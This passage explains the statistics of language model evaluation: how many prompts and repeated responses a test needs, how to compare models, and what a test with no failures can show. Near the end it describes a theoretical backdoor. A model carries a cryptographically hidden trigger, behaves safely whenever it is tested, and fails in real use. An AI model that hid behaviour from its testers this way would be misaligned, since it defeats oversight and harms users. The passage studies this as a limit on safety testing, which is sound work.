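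A confidence interval can be much wider when it covers new problems rather than only the ones tested. For GPT-4.1, which solved 59.6% of the programming problems, Zhou and colleagues calculated a 95% interval 4.1 points wide for the 99 problems tested and 18.2 points wide for new problems of the same kind. Pooling all 495 runs gave a width of 8.6 points, which is too wide for the tested problems and too narrow for new ones.

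Published intervals often leave out the variance between prompts. Messing found that several benchmarks calculate their intervals from repeated runs of the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card does the same, and says that the intervals may be too narrow. These intervals support the claim "the model solves 60% of these tasks", but not "the model solves 60% of tasks like these". Messing notes that almost all evaluation claims are of the second kind.

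Repeats are also necessary when the conclusion is about a single prompt. For example, a tester who needs to know how often a model gives instructions for making a particular poison can't learn that from its responses to other requests. The tester has to estimate the *per-prompt failure probability*, the chance that one response to this prompt shows the failure. If that probability is 10%, the standard error of the estimate is 6.7 percentage points with 20 responses, 4.2 with 50 and 3.0 with 100.

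### Why experiments recommend different numbers

Researchers have recommended anything from one response per prompt to about 100. Most of the disagreement comes from what they were trying to measure.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) aimed to label every prompt correctly. Larsen collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful requests from each of four small models, five at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases. The majority label of three responses matched it in 95.1% of cases, and the majority label of ten in 97.8%.

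The number of responses needed per prompt depends heavily on temperature. Larsen compared single responses with the majority of five generated at the same temperature, and they matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. All these figures are somewhat too high because the smaller samples came from the same responses that determined the majority.

Testing each prompt with a single response doesn't bias the average, even though it carries a 7.5% chance of mislabelling a prompt. Some prompts look safer than they are and others look less safe, and these errors cancel out. Llama complied fully in 5.9% of responses. One response to each of the 876 requests would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

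The majority label can mislead a safety tester. A request that gets full compliance in 4 of 20 responses counts as refused, although someone who kept trying would soon succeed. Larsen calculated that, for prompts where a model had complied at least once, the median expected number of tries before compliance was two.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates failure probabilities instead of assigning labels, which takes more responses. Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, with up to 100 responses to each prompt, and found that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 responses. The standard error keeps falling after that, so when an estimate counts as settled depends on how much error the tester will accept.

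These repeats are much less informative about new prompts. At temperature 0, one of Broadwater's models, Gemma 3N, failed in 19.5% of 9,000 responses, counting failures to refuse as well as harmful output. If those responses were independent, the standard error would be 0.4 points. If the model always failed on some prompts and never on the others, it would be 4.2 points, the same as with one response to each of the 90 prompts. The true standard error for new prompts is between the two.

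Significance tests can need even more repeats. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that for many common metrics, even 5 to 10 responses per item from each model and each team of human evaluators were too few for a reliable test. People often disagree about the right answer, so the repeats have to average out their disagreement as well as the model's variation. This probably explains some of the difference from Larsen's result.

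*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated eight models on AI4Math, a mathematics benchmark, with three runs per setting, because leaderboards often rely on a single run. Repeated runs can show whether the models' ranking changes by chance on the same problems, but not whether it would change on new ones.

Some researchers collect many repeats because they want to describe the spread between responses. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) uses 30 runs per configuration to show how the quality and cost of a model's reasoning vary from run to run. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data science prompt about 100 times to measure how often the model completes the task, gets the right answer and writes code that runs. Neither count is a sensible default for measuring an average score.

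Part of the measured response variance may come from the judge. Larsen found that even when Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to a prompt at temperature 0, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sometimes labelled them inconsistently, doing so for 9 of 154 prompts. Repeats average out this inconsistency, but it may make a model seem more erratic than it is.

### Rewording the prompts

A tester also has to choose the wording, including how to phrase the instructions, what order to list the answers in, and whether to label them with letters or numbers. Another tester could reasonably make different choices and get a different score. The *wording variance* is the variance of a model's average score across wordings.

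Most tests use one template for all their prompts, so adding prompts doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the template's wording. Suppose scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of 2 points. In the earlier example, 800 prompts asked once each had a standard error of 1.6 points. Including the variation between templates raises it to 2.6, and adding more prompts in the same template can't bring it below 2.0.

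The tester can reduce this error by using several template wordings, which takes extra writing but no extra responses. If *w* wordings are shared evenly and at random among the prompts, the contribution of the wording variance is divided by *w*. With eight templates, each used for 100 prompts, the standard error falls from 2.6 to 1.8 points.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, describe how to choose the number of wordings. The tester runs a fairly cheap model on many rewordings, 100 in their experiments, and treats the average score as the true score. The tester then draws smaller sets from the 100 and finds the smallest size at which a set's average is usually close enough to the true score. Lior and colleagues suggest within 1 point at least 90% of the time. If the standard deviation between wordings is 2 points, the normal approximation gives about 11 wordings for that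 target.

In tests of five leading models of the time on three benchmarks, the number of prompt wordings needed differed by model and by benchmark. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, needed at least as many wordings as the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so a tester could use the small one to choose a safe number. This could save money, because running the 70B model cost $420, compared with $60 to $100 for each of the other four.

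Estimates of how much wording matters vary widely. On MMLU, Messing found that wording explained only 2.7% of the variance in the score, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions of the instructions. A fifth version didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they were cut off. Messing excluded this version because it changed the answer format. Including it and scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. The estimate therefore depends largely on which rewordings the tester accepts as the same question.

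*Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance in performance into item difficulty, wording and run-to-run variation. According to Messing, it attributes nearly half of that variance to rewording. But it runs each wording only once, so any run-to-run variation counts as an effect of wording, and the figure is an upper limit on that effect.

To separate the effect of rewording from random variation between responses, a tester has to repeat the original wording as well as try new ones. This takes many responses. Suppose a tester collects 20 responses to the original wording of one prompt and four to a reworded version, and the model shows the behaviour about half the time. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.25/20 + 0.25/4), or 27 percentage points, so even a large difference could easily be due to chance. Doing the same with 100 different prompts would reduce the standard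 error of the average difference to 2.7 points or a little more, depending on how much the effect of rewording varies between prompts.

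## How many responses does it take to tell two models apart?

Suppose a developer's current model passes 80% of its test prompts and a new version passes 83%. The gap may be due to chance. Measuring a single rate near 80% to within 3 points takes about 680 independent responses, but showing that two models differ by 3 points can take about 2,790 from each.

The number of responses needed depends on two probabilities that the tester chooses. A *false positive* is a test result that shows a difference between two equally good models, and testers usually accept a 5% chance of one. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a stated size, and the usual target is 80%. The *smallest detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that the test can detect with that power.

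Let *s* be the standard error of the measured difference. If the models are equally good, the measured difference falls within 1.96*s* of zero 95% of the time, so the tester declares a difference only when it falls outside that range. To land outside it 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84*s* beyond the threshold, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This gives

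smallest detectable difference = 1.96*s* + 0.84*s* = 2.80*s*.

With *n* prompts, *s* is √(*V*/*n*), where *V* is the variance of the difference between one mark from each model. Solving for *n* gives

number of prompts = 7.85 × *V*/difference².

If the models answer different prompts, *V* is the sum of their two variances. For scores near 80%, each variance is about 0.16, so *V* is 0.32 and detecting a 3-point difference takes 7.85 × 0.32/0.03², or about 2,790 prompts per model. At the average leaderboard price of $1.84 per agent run, testing both models would cost about $10,300. The formula assumes that the tester fixes the number of prompts in advance. Checking the results as they arrive requires a different method, which a later section covers.

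### Giving both models the same prompts

The tester can halve that bill by giving both models the same prompts and subtracting one mark from the other on each. This is a *paired* comparison. A hard prompt tends to pull both models down, so its difficulty largely cancels in the subtraction. The variance of the difference becomes

*V* = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × correlation × √(variance of A × variance of B).

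With a correlation of 0.5, *V* falls from 0.32 to 0.16 and the number of prompts needed falls to about 1,395. Testing both models on them would cost about $5,100.

For pass/fail marks, *V* is almost exactly the share of prompts that one model passes and the other fails. In the example, the models disagree on 16% of prompts. A 3-point lead would mean the new version wins on 9.5% and loses on 6.5%. The other 84% of prompts give no information about which model is better, and McNemar's test, the standard paired test for pass/fail marks, leaves them out. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that all twelve models got the same mark on 148 of the 406 questions in a benchmark of Indian financial regulation.

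A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks *V* is close to *p*(1 − *p*), its value when the correlation is 0.5. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that across 40 comparisons among five small open models, pairing reduced the number of prompts needed by a median factor of 2.15, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39.

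Closely related systems disagree on fewer questions, so a smaller test can separate them. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examined changes to systems that answer questions about videos. Adding extra evidence to the prompt changed whether the answer was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. So a 3.0-point gain from this change was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from choosing video frames differently, which altered more of the results.

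Pairing requires no extra responses, but the tester has to keep the mark for every prompt, because how often the models disagreed can't be calculated from the two averages. A developer who kept the old model's marks needs to run only the new model, provided nothing else in the test has changed.

### How far repeated responses help

Pairing cancels the difficulty that the models share, but it can't cancel the luck in their separate responses. Suppose each model has a prompt variance of 0.10 and a response variance of 0.06. With a correlation of 0.5 between single marks, the prompt variance left in the difference is only 0.04, while the two response variances add up to 0.12. If each model gives *k* responses to each prompt,

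*V* = 0.04 + 0.12/*k*.

| Responses per prompt from each model | Prompts needed for a 3-point difference | Responses from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,395 | 1,395 |
| 2 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 4 | 610 | 2,440 |
| 10 | 450 | 4,500 |
| Unlimited | 350 | Unlimited |

As with a single score, repeating each prompt reduces the number of prompts needed but increases the total number of responses. Even with many repeats, the comparison needs at least 350 prompts, because different prompts are hard for each model.

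Repeated responses reduce uncertainty more in a comparison between models than in a single model's score. Zhou and colleagues, who looked at one model at a time, found that differences between programming problems outweighed differences between runs. Wang found that for paired differences between models, variance between responses is usually the larger part. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from the responses. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, it was about a sixth of the standard error from the responses for two training runs that started from the same model. Averaging each task over five successive saved versions of the models, instead of using one response per task, increased the gap between those runs from an uncertain 1.7 standard errors to a clear 3.5.

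A widely quoted example of this calculation contains a mistake. Miller finds that a test with no response variance needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The example treats a correlation of 0.5 as cutting the variance by a third rather than by half, as Miller's formula gives. Correcting this reduces the requirement to 727 questions.

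### What common benchmarks can distinguish

The same formula gives the smallest detectable difference for a benchmark of fixed size. The table uses the variances from the example above.

| Prompts | Different prompts for each model | Same prompts, one response | Same prompts, four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (AIME 2024) | 28.9 points | 20.5 points | 13.5 points |
| 164 (HumanEval) | 12.4 points | 8.8 points | 5.8 points |
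| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 7.1 points | 5.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 12,032 (MMLU-Pro) | 1.4 points | 1.0 point | 0.7 points |

A model at 80% can't improve by 20.5 points, so one pass through 30 problems can show that a rival is much worse but is unlikely to show that it is better. The normal approximation is also rough at this size. An exact paired test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, because five would all go the same way by chance 6.25% of the time. Six such disagreements make a difference of 20 points on 30 problems and 10 points on 60.

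*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applied this reasoning to its own test, which used 60 tasks per benchmark to evaluate methods for making agents more reliable. A method that fixed 5% of tasks and broke none would have had a 7.9% chance of producing a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken 157 tasks.

The smallest detectable difference also grows as the systems disagree more often. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on what they may do, has 45 paired scenarios. Its smallest detectable difference is 18.5 points if the two sides of a comparison disagree on 10 scenarios and 42.4 points if they disagree on all 45.

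For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Wang gives lower figures of 11 points when the two models get different prompts, 8 when they get the same prompts, and 2 to 4 when they also answer each prompt many times. These are the smallest measured differences that would count as significant, at 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true difference of that size would produce a significant result only half the time, so the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large for 80% power.

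A test that is too small also exaggerates the differences it finds. Suppose two models differ by 3 points and each answers HumanEval's 164 problems once. The test has about a 16% chance of detecting the difference, and a measured gap counts as a detection only if it is at least 6.1 points. In every correct detection, the measured gap would therefore be at least twice as large as the real one.

### When the test finds no difference

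A developer who has made a model cheaper to run may want to show that it is still as good as the original. To do this, the developer has to choose a margin, such as 2 points, and show that the true difference lies inside it. The usual method is to check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fits between −2 and +2. Failing to find a statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small enough test would fail to find one between any two models.

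Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions it takes to tell a model apart from a compressed version, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. Across 1,707 published comparisons, the compressed and original models disagreed on a median of 12% of questions. At that rate, a test needs 1,855 questions for 80% power if the two models are truly equal, and more if they aren't. Treating the two models' results as unrelated would raise the number to 7,722.

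Two models can score nearly the same and still disagree on many problems. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems, and their scores differed by 0.58 points. The first version alone was right on 9.1% of the problems, and the second alone was right on 8.5%. With that much disagreement, showing that the versions were equal to within 2 points would have taken 2,730 problems. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a margin set in advance or the prompt-by-prompt results a reader would need to check the claim.

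### Comparing two error bars by eye

Overlap between error bars, which readers often use to decide whether two models differ, can mislead in both directions. Suppose two models score 80% and 84% on the same 500 prompts. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from 76.5% to 83.5% and from 80.8% to 87.2%. But if the correlation between the models' scores across prompts is 0.5, the paired standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, and the 4-point gap is significant.

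Two 95% confidence intervals that just touch are strong evidence that the models differ. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 0.6% of the time. If the bars show one standard error instead, bars that just touch are weak evidence, because equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. Both figures assume that the models' scores are independent, and they are usually lower when both models answer the same prompts.

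### Why a ranking needs more prompts

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a tester who allowed a 5% false positive rate for each pair would expect two or three false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 45 comparisons, this raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.26 and multiplies the prompts needed by 2.14, so detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,990 prompts instead of 1,395. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) ranks 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, which makes 666 pairs. With a sample of 100, the correction raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Getting back to 0.28 would take a sample almost three times as large.

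Models next to each other in a ranking tend to have similar scores, and detecting a 1-point gap takes nine times as many prompts as detecting a 3-point gap. Chance alone can produce a convincing ranking of equally good models. If ten models all had a true rate of 80% and answered the same 500 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair's results, the best would typically score about 4 points above the worst.

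Many score gaps on real leaderboards come from tests with too few questions to support them. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if it is at least 2.80 standard errors, which is stricter than the usual significance threshold. Of the 40 comparisons among small models, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved, even though the benchmark has 12,032 questions.

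In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited a ranking of eight open model variants. The ranking measured how consistently each model extracted the same rules and conditions from a prompt when asked repeatedly. Sarkar drew 10,000 new samples from the prompts, with replacement, and ranked the models again each time. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the usable samples, and the second worst kept its place in 86%. The top two each kept theirs in 68%, and the middle four kept theirs in 27% to 48%.

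The lowest ranks were more stable because the gaps between scores were wider there. The two worst models scored 0.39 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the top two scored 0.96 and 0.94. The first-placed model's score also came from only 3 prompts, compared with 22 for the second. A model can lose its rank by moving a single place, so 27% doesn't imply that a middle model might be the best. The order also depended on which round of testing Sarkar used for prompts that had been through more than one. Switching between two reasonable rules for choosing the round changed four of the eight scores and three of the ranks.

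A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares each model with every other in paired tests, corrects for the number of comparisons, and counts the significant results. If 3 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 2 are significantly worse, its range is 4th to 13th. On the abstract algebra questions in MMLU, the tests could not distinguish any of the paper's 15 models from the others, while on high school macroeconomics the models separated into groups.

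Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations also show that resampled ranks like Sarkar's can make an order look more settled than it is. When some models were truly tied, rank intervals from resampling contained all the tied positions only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from corrected tests.

### How rarely papers test their comparisons

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that ran a test could be smaller, since papers that only reported error bars also counted.

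A statistical test doesn't help much if the benchmark is too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined claimed improvements on GLUE, then a standard benchmark of language understanding tasks. On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed improvement was well below the smallest detectable difference. The paper estimated that only 46% of past comparisons would have had adequate power.

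### Planning tools and what they need to know

Software can do these calculations before a tester pays for any responses. Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026), in *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, introduced sk-power, a free Python library that simulates evaluations, estimates the smallest detectable difference and checks how reliable a reported gain is. Such a simulation generates thousands of imaginary test results from assumed pass rates and runs the planned statistical test on each. The share of significant results is the power. Simulation is useful when the design is too complicated for a simple formula. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of agents persuading and deceiving each other, used simulation to plan tests across many model pairs and settings. The study could detect effects as small as 2 or 3 points when averaged over all its trials, but it couldn't reliably detect effects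 below 40 points in a single combination of model pair and setting with 40 trials.

Kotawala's llm-power calculates how many prompts a paired comparison needs from the two models' pass rates and their correlation. It uses the variance of the difference between the models' scores, where it is easy to use one model's variance by mistake. For pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the correct answer is 1,028 prompts, but using one model's variance gives 515.

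The tester has to supply the assumptions, whatever tool does the calculation. The most important is the size of the difference to detect, because the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. In the paired example, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 500 prompts, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 3,140. The tester should choose the smallest difference that would change the decision, such as the improvement that would justify paying for a more expensive model. A small pilot is a poor guide to this choice because its estimate is too noisy. With 50 paired prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 5.7 points, so the pilot could easily show a 6-point gain when there is none.

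The tester also has to guess either the correlation between the two models' scores or how often the models will disagree. To detect a 3-point difference, the test needs about 1,950 prompts if the correlation is 0.3 and about 840 if it is 0.7. Results from earlier models on the same benchmark are the best basis for this guess. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If two models disagreed on 8 of 50 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for the disagreement rate would be 8% to 29%, and the full test could need anywhere from about 700 to 2,500 prompts.

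When prompts come in groups, the calculation also needs an assumption about how much the difference between the models varies from group to group. The fourth and fifth models on Kotawala's MMLU-Pro list were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 questions would have been enough to resolve that gap, but the gap came mainly from particular subjects. Treating the 14 subjects as clusters raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

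*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a similar problem in its own planning. Its power calculation used a pilot of 42 pairs of runs to determine how many pairs to collect, but did not account for how many different tasks they came from. The full study ran each of 36 tasks 13 times per model. Because runs of the same task were alike, the variance was between 2.4 and 12.4 times what the same number of independent pairs would have given. The study's power therefore depended on the number of tasks, which no one had calculated.

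## What does a test with no failures show?

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 requests for dangerous help and the model refuses all of them. The measured failure rate is zero, but a model that complied with one request in 500 would still pass this test about 55% of the time. A test with no failures can only rule out failure rates so high that the tester would almost certainly have seen a failure, so it can't show that the model never fails.

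If the true failure rate is *p*, each response is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent responses are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of language models.

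| Clean responses | 3/*n* | Exact bound | Possible failures per million uses | Cost at 5.6 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.994% | 9,936 | $17 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% | 998 | $168 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.0000999% | 1 | $168,000 |

If people use the model a million times a day, 3,000 clean responses are compatible with nearly 1,000 failures every day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes 3 million clean responses, which would cost $5.5 million for average agent runs. Tests on this scale exist for cheap responses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million for models that never failed on a particular question template. A limit that low requires more than half a million clean responses.

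The 3/*n* bound is one-sided, so its entire 5% risk of error is the risk that the true failure rate is above the bound. A two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% for that risk, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7/*n*. With one failure, the one-sided bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

### The chance of missing a failure

A tester planning a test can use the same formula to find the chance that a failure that occurs at a given rate never appears in the responses.

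| True failure rate | 300 responses | 3,000 responses | 3 million responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74.1% | 5.0% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.0% | 74.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.97% | 99.7% | 5.0% |

A tester needs 299 responses to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures when the true failure rate is 1 in 100, and 2,995 when it is 1 in 1,000. Kaur compared these numbers with the sizes of eight public test sets, which are big enough to catch common failures but not to reliably catch rare ones. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for a rate of 1 in 100, but at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a test with it would show no failures about 59% of the time. For the largest set, with 2,100 questions, the figure is 12%.

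### When the responses come from few prompts

Both calculations assume independent responses. Suppose the 3,000 clean responses came from 30 prompts, with 100 responses to each, and that each prompt either always triggers the failure or never does. The first response to a prompt then shows whether it triggers the failure, and the other 99 add no information. The tester has only 30 independent observations, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, which means that almost one in ten prompts of this kind could trigger the failure every time.

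Most of Zhou and colleagues' programming problems came close to this all-or-nothing pattern. But some prompts trigger a failure only occasionally, and repeating each prompt helps to find them. The table assumes that all the prompts that can trigger a failure do so equally often and that the rest never do.

| How often a triggering prompt fails | Bound on the share of triggering prompts | Bound on the overall failure rate |
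|---|---|---|
| Always | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 responses | 9.5% | 0.95% |
| 1 in 100 responses | 15.0% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 1,000 responses | 99.8% | 0.10% |

With 3,000 different prompts asked once each, the bound on the overall failure rate would be 0.1% in every row. Repeating 30 prompts gives an equally good bound only if the failures are spread thinly over nearly all prompts, and the tester can't learn that from a test with no failures.

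Kaur suggests a rough correction for when responses to the same prompt are partly correlated. The tester divides the number of responses by 1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation, where *k* is the number of responses per prompt. With 100 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 3,000 responses count as about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation, so the tester has to take it from other data.

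Published results don't always give enough detail for such a correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test that collected five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not a rate per response, which is what users experience.

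The opposite plan, with many prompts and few responses to each, shows little about any single prompt. Three responses without a failure only bound that prompt's failure probability at 63%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 responses per configuration and found failures in every model, including a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0. A prompt that fails 5.5% of the time would still give three responses without a failure 84% of the time. The paper's conclusion that testing with few samples systematically underestimates risk is true when searching for prompts that can fail, but not when estimating the average failure rate.

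If an agent can try again, the bound also depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a dangerous task with four steps and a test in which the agent failed all ten attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these 40 results support an upper bound of 1% on its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, they support the same bound for only 10 attempts.

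### What prior evidence changes

A 95% upper bound of 0.1% means that if the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, a test with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.1%. To calculate that probability, the tester needs a prior.

Even priors meant to express ignorance can give quite different answers. With a uniform prior, the tester needs 2,994 responses without a failure to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 0.1%, one fewer than in the calculation without a prior. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, the tester needs only about 1,920, because it puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%.

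Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, applied the Jeffreys prior to each of 100 harmful prompts because they expected a model to refuse any given prompt either nearly always or almost never. After ten refusals out of ten, this prior gives a 69% probability that the model answers that prompt less than 5% of the time, while a uniform prior gives 43%. After 50 refusals out of 50, the two priors give 98% and 93%, so the choice of prior matters much less.

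The repeated responses also changed the test's result. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini refused 98 of the 100 prompts. After 50 responses to each prompt at temperature 1, the most likely number of prompts it refused more than 95% of the time was 94.

A tester may have evidence of safety before the test starts, such as results from a similar model or a separate filter that blocks harmful output. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents a cautious way to use such evidence. The tester states only one belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a strict target. The method finds the least favourable prior that fits this belief. If the test has no failures, this prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target and the other 10% just above the rate that the tester hopes to rule out.

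Each clean response is slightly more likely at the target than at the higher rate, so it shifts the odds slightly towards the target. The number of clean responses needed for 95% confidence is about

*n* = ln(19 × (1 − prior confidence)/prior confidence)/(rate to rule out − target),

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%. Suppose a tester wants to rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 and the target is 1 in 100,000.

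| Prior confidence that the model meets the target | Clean responses needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,190 |
| 50% | 2,970 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% or more | None |

Good prior evidence can therefore reduce the number of responses needed by three quarters. The danger, shown in the last row, is that a tester who is confident enough beforehand doesn't have to test at all. In the original example, Zhao and colleagues calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a fatality to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The standard calculation gave 275 million miles. With 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, the figure was 69 million miles, and with 10% it was 476 million. A report that uses a prior should state it and give the evidence for it, because a reader who doesn't accept the prior has no reason to accept the conclusion.

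The number of responses needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks it equally likely that a model has a given failure rate or half that rate, and who regards releasing a model with the higher rate as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Before approving release, the regulator needs a test with no failures that makes the lower rate 100 times as likely as the higher one. This takes 915 responses if the higher rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

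The assessor may also doubt that the responses are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that, in that case, further clean runs can eventually lower confidence in the software. If failures come in clusters, even unreliable software can run for a long time without failing, so a very long clean record can start to look more like a sign of clustering than of a low failure rate. They warn in a related paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, that assuming independence can make conclusions from clean tests extremely optimistic. A language model tester can avoid one source of dependence by starting a fresh conversation for each response, but responses to the same prompt will still tend to fail together.

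### Failures tied to rare triggers

The 3/*n* bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model fails whenever a request contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one real request in ten but only one test prompt in 10,000. A test with 3,000 prompts would still show no failures 74% of the time.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general limit for this situation. The proof compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when it meets the trigger. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the two models give the same results, and the tester has to make the same estimate for both. In the example, the true failure rates are 0 and 10%, so any single estimate is at least 5 points away from one of them. This happens 74% of the time, so for at least one of the models the average error is 3.7 points or more.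 Srivastava's formula gives a weaker limit of 1.9 points:

average error ≥ ¼ × share of real uses with the trigger × increase in failure rate × (1 − share of test prompts with the trigger)ⁿ.

The formula assumes that the tester draws prompts at random. A tester who chooses each prompt after seeing earlier responses might do better, so Srivastava also considers triggers scattered at random over all possible prompts, which leaves no pattern to follow. But scattered triggers would be as rare in real use as in testing. If one prompt in 10,000 is a trigger and the tester makes 3,000 queries, Srivastava's theorem for this case guarantees an average error of less than 0.002 percentage points.

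Srivastava relies on cryptography to make triggers common in use but impossible for a tester to find. The model checks each input for something like a digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. This could describe a backdoor planted by a developer or an intruder, but it's a poor description of ordinary failures, which usually have causes a tester can guess, such as an unusual language or a very long conversation. The theorem also fails if the tester can run the model's checking function, because they could then construct a valid trigger.

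The assumption of identical behaviour is also strong, because a model with a hidden failure might give the tester a clue by behaving slightly oddly on similar prompts. Srivastava acknowledges that the proofs use worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave like them.

It is much more plausible that test prompts differ from real requests. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attackers' prompts, which matter more for the most serious harms.

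One remedy is to use a probe, a tool that detects from the model's internal state whether a trigger is active. By Srivastava's calculation, guaranteeing an error below 1 point with 95% confidence takes about 990,000 samples even with a perfect probe, and the tester needs real deployment inputs to run the probe on. A tester with those inputs could instead collect and judge the model's responses to them, and about 18,400 responses would be enough by the same inequality that Srivastava uses. Most of the benefit in this theorem therefore comes from having realistic inputs, not from looking inside the model.

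### What finitely many queries can establish

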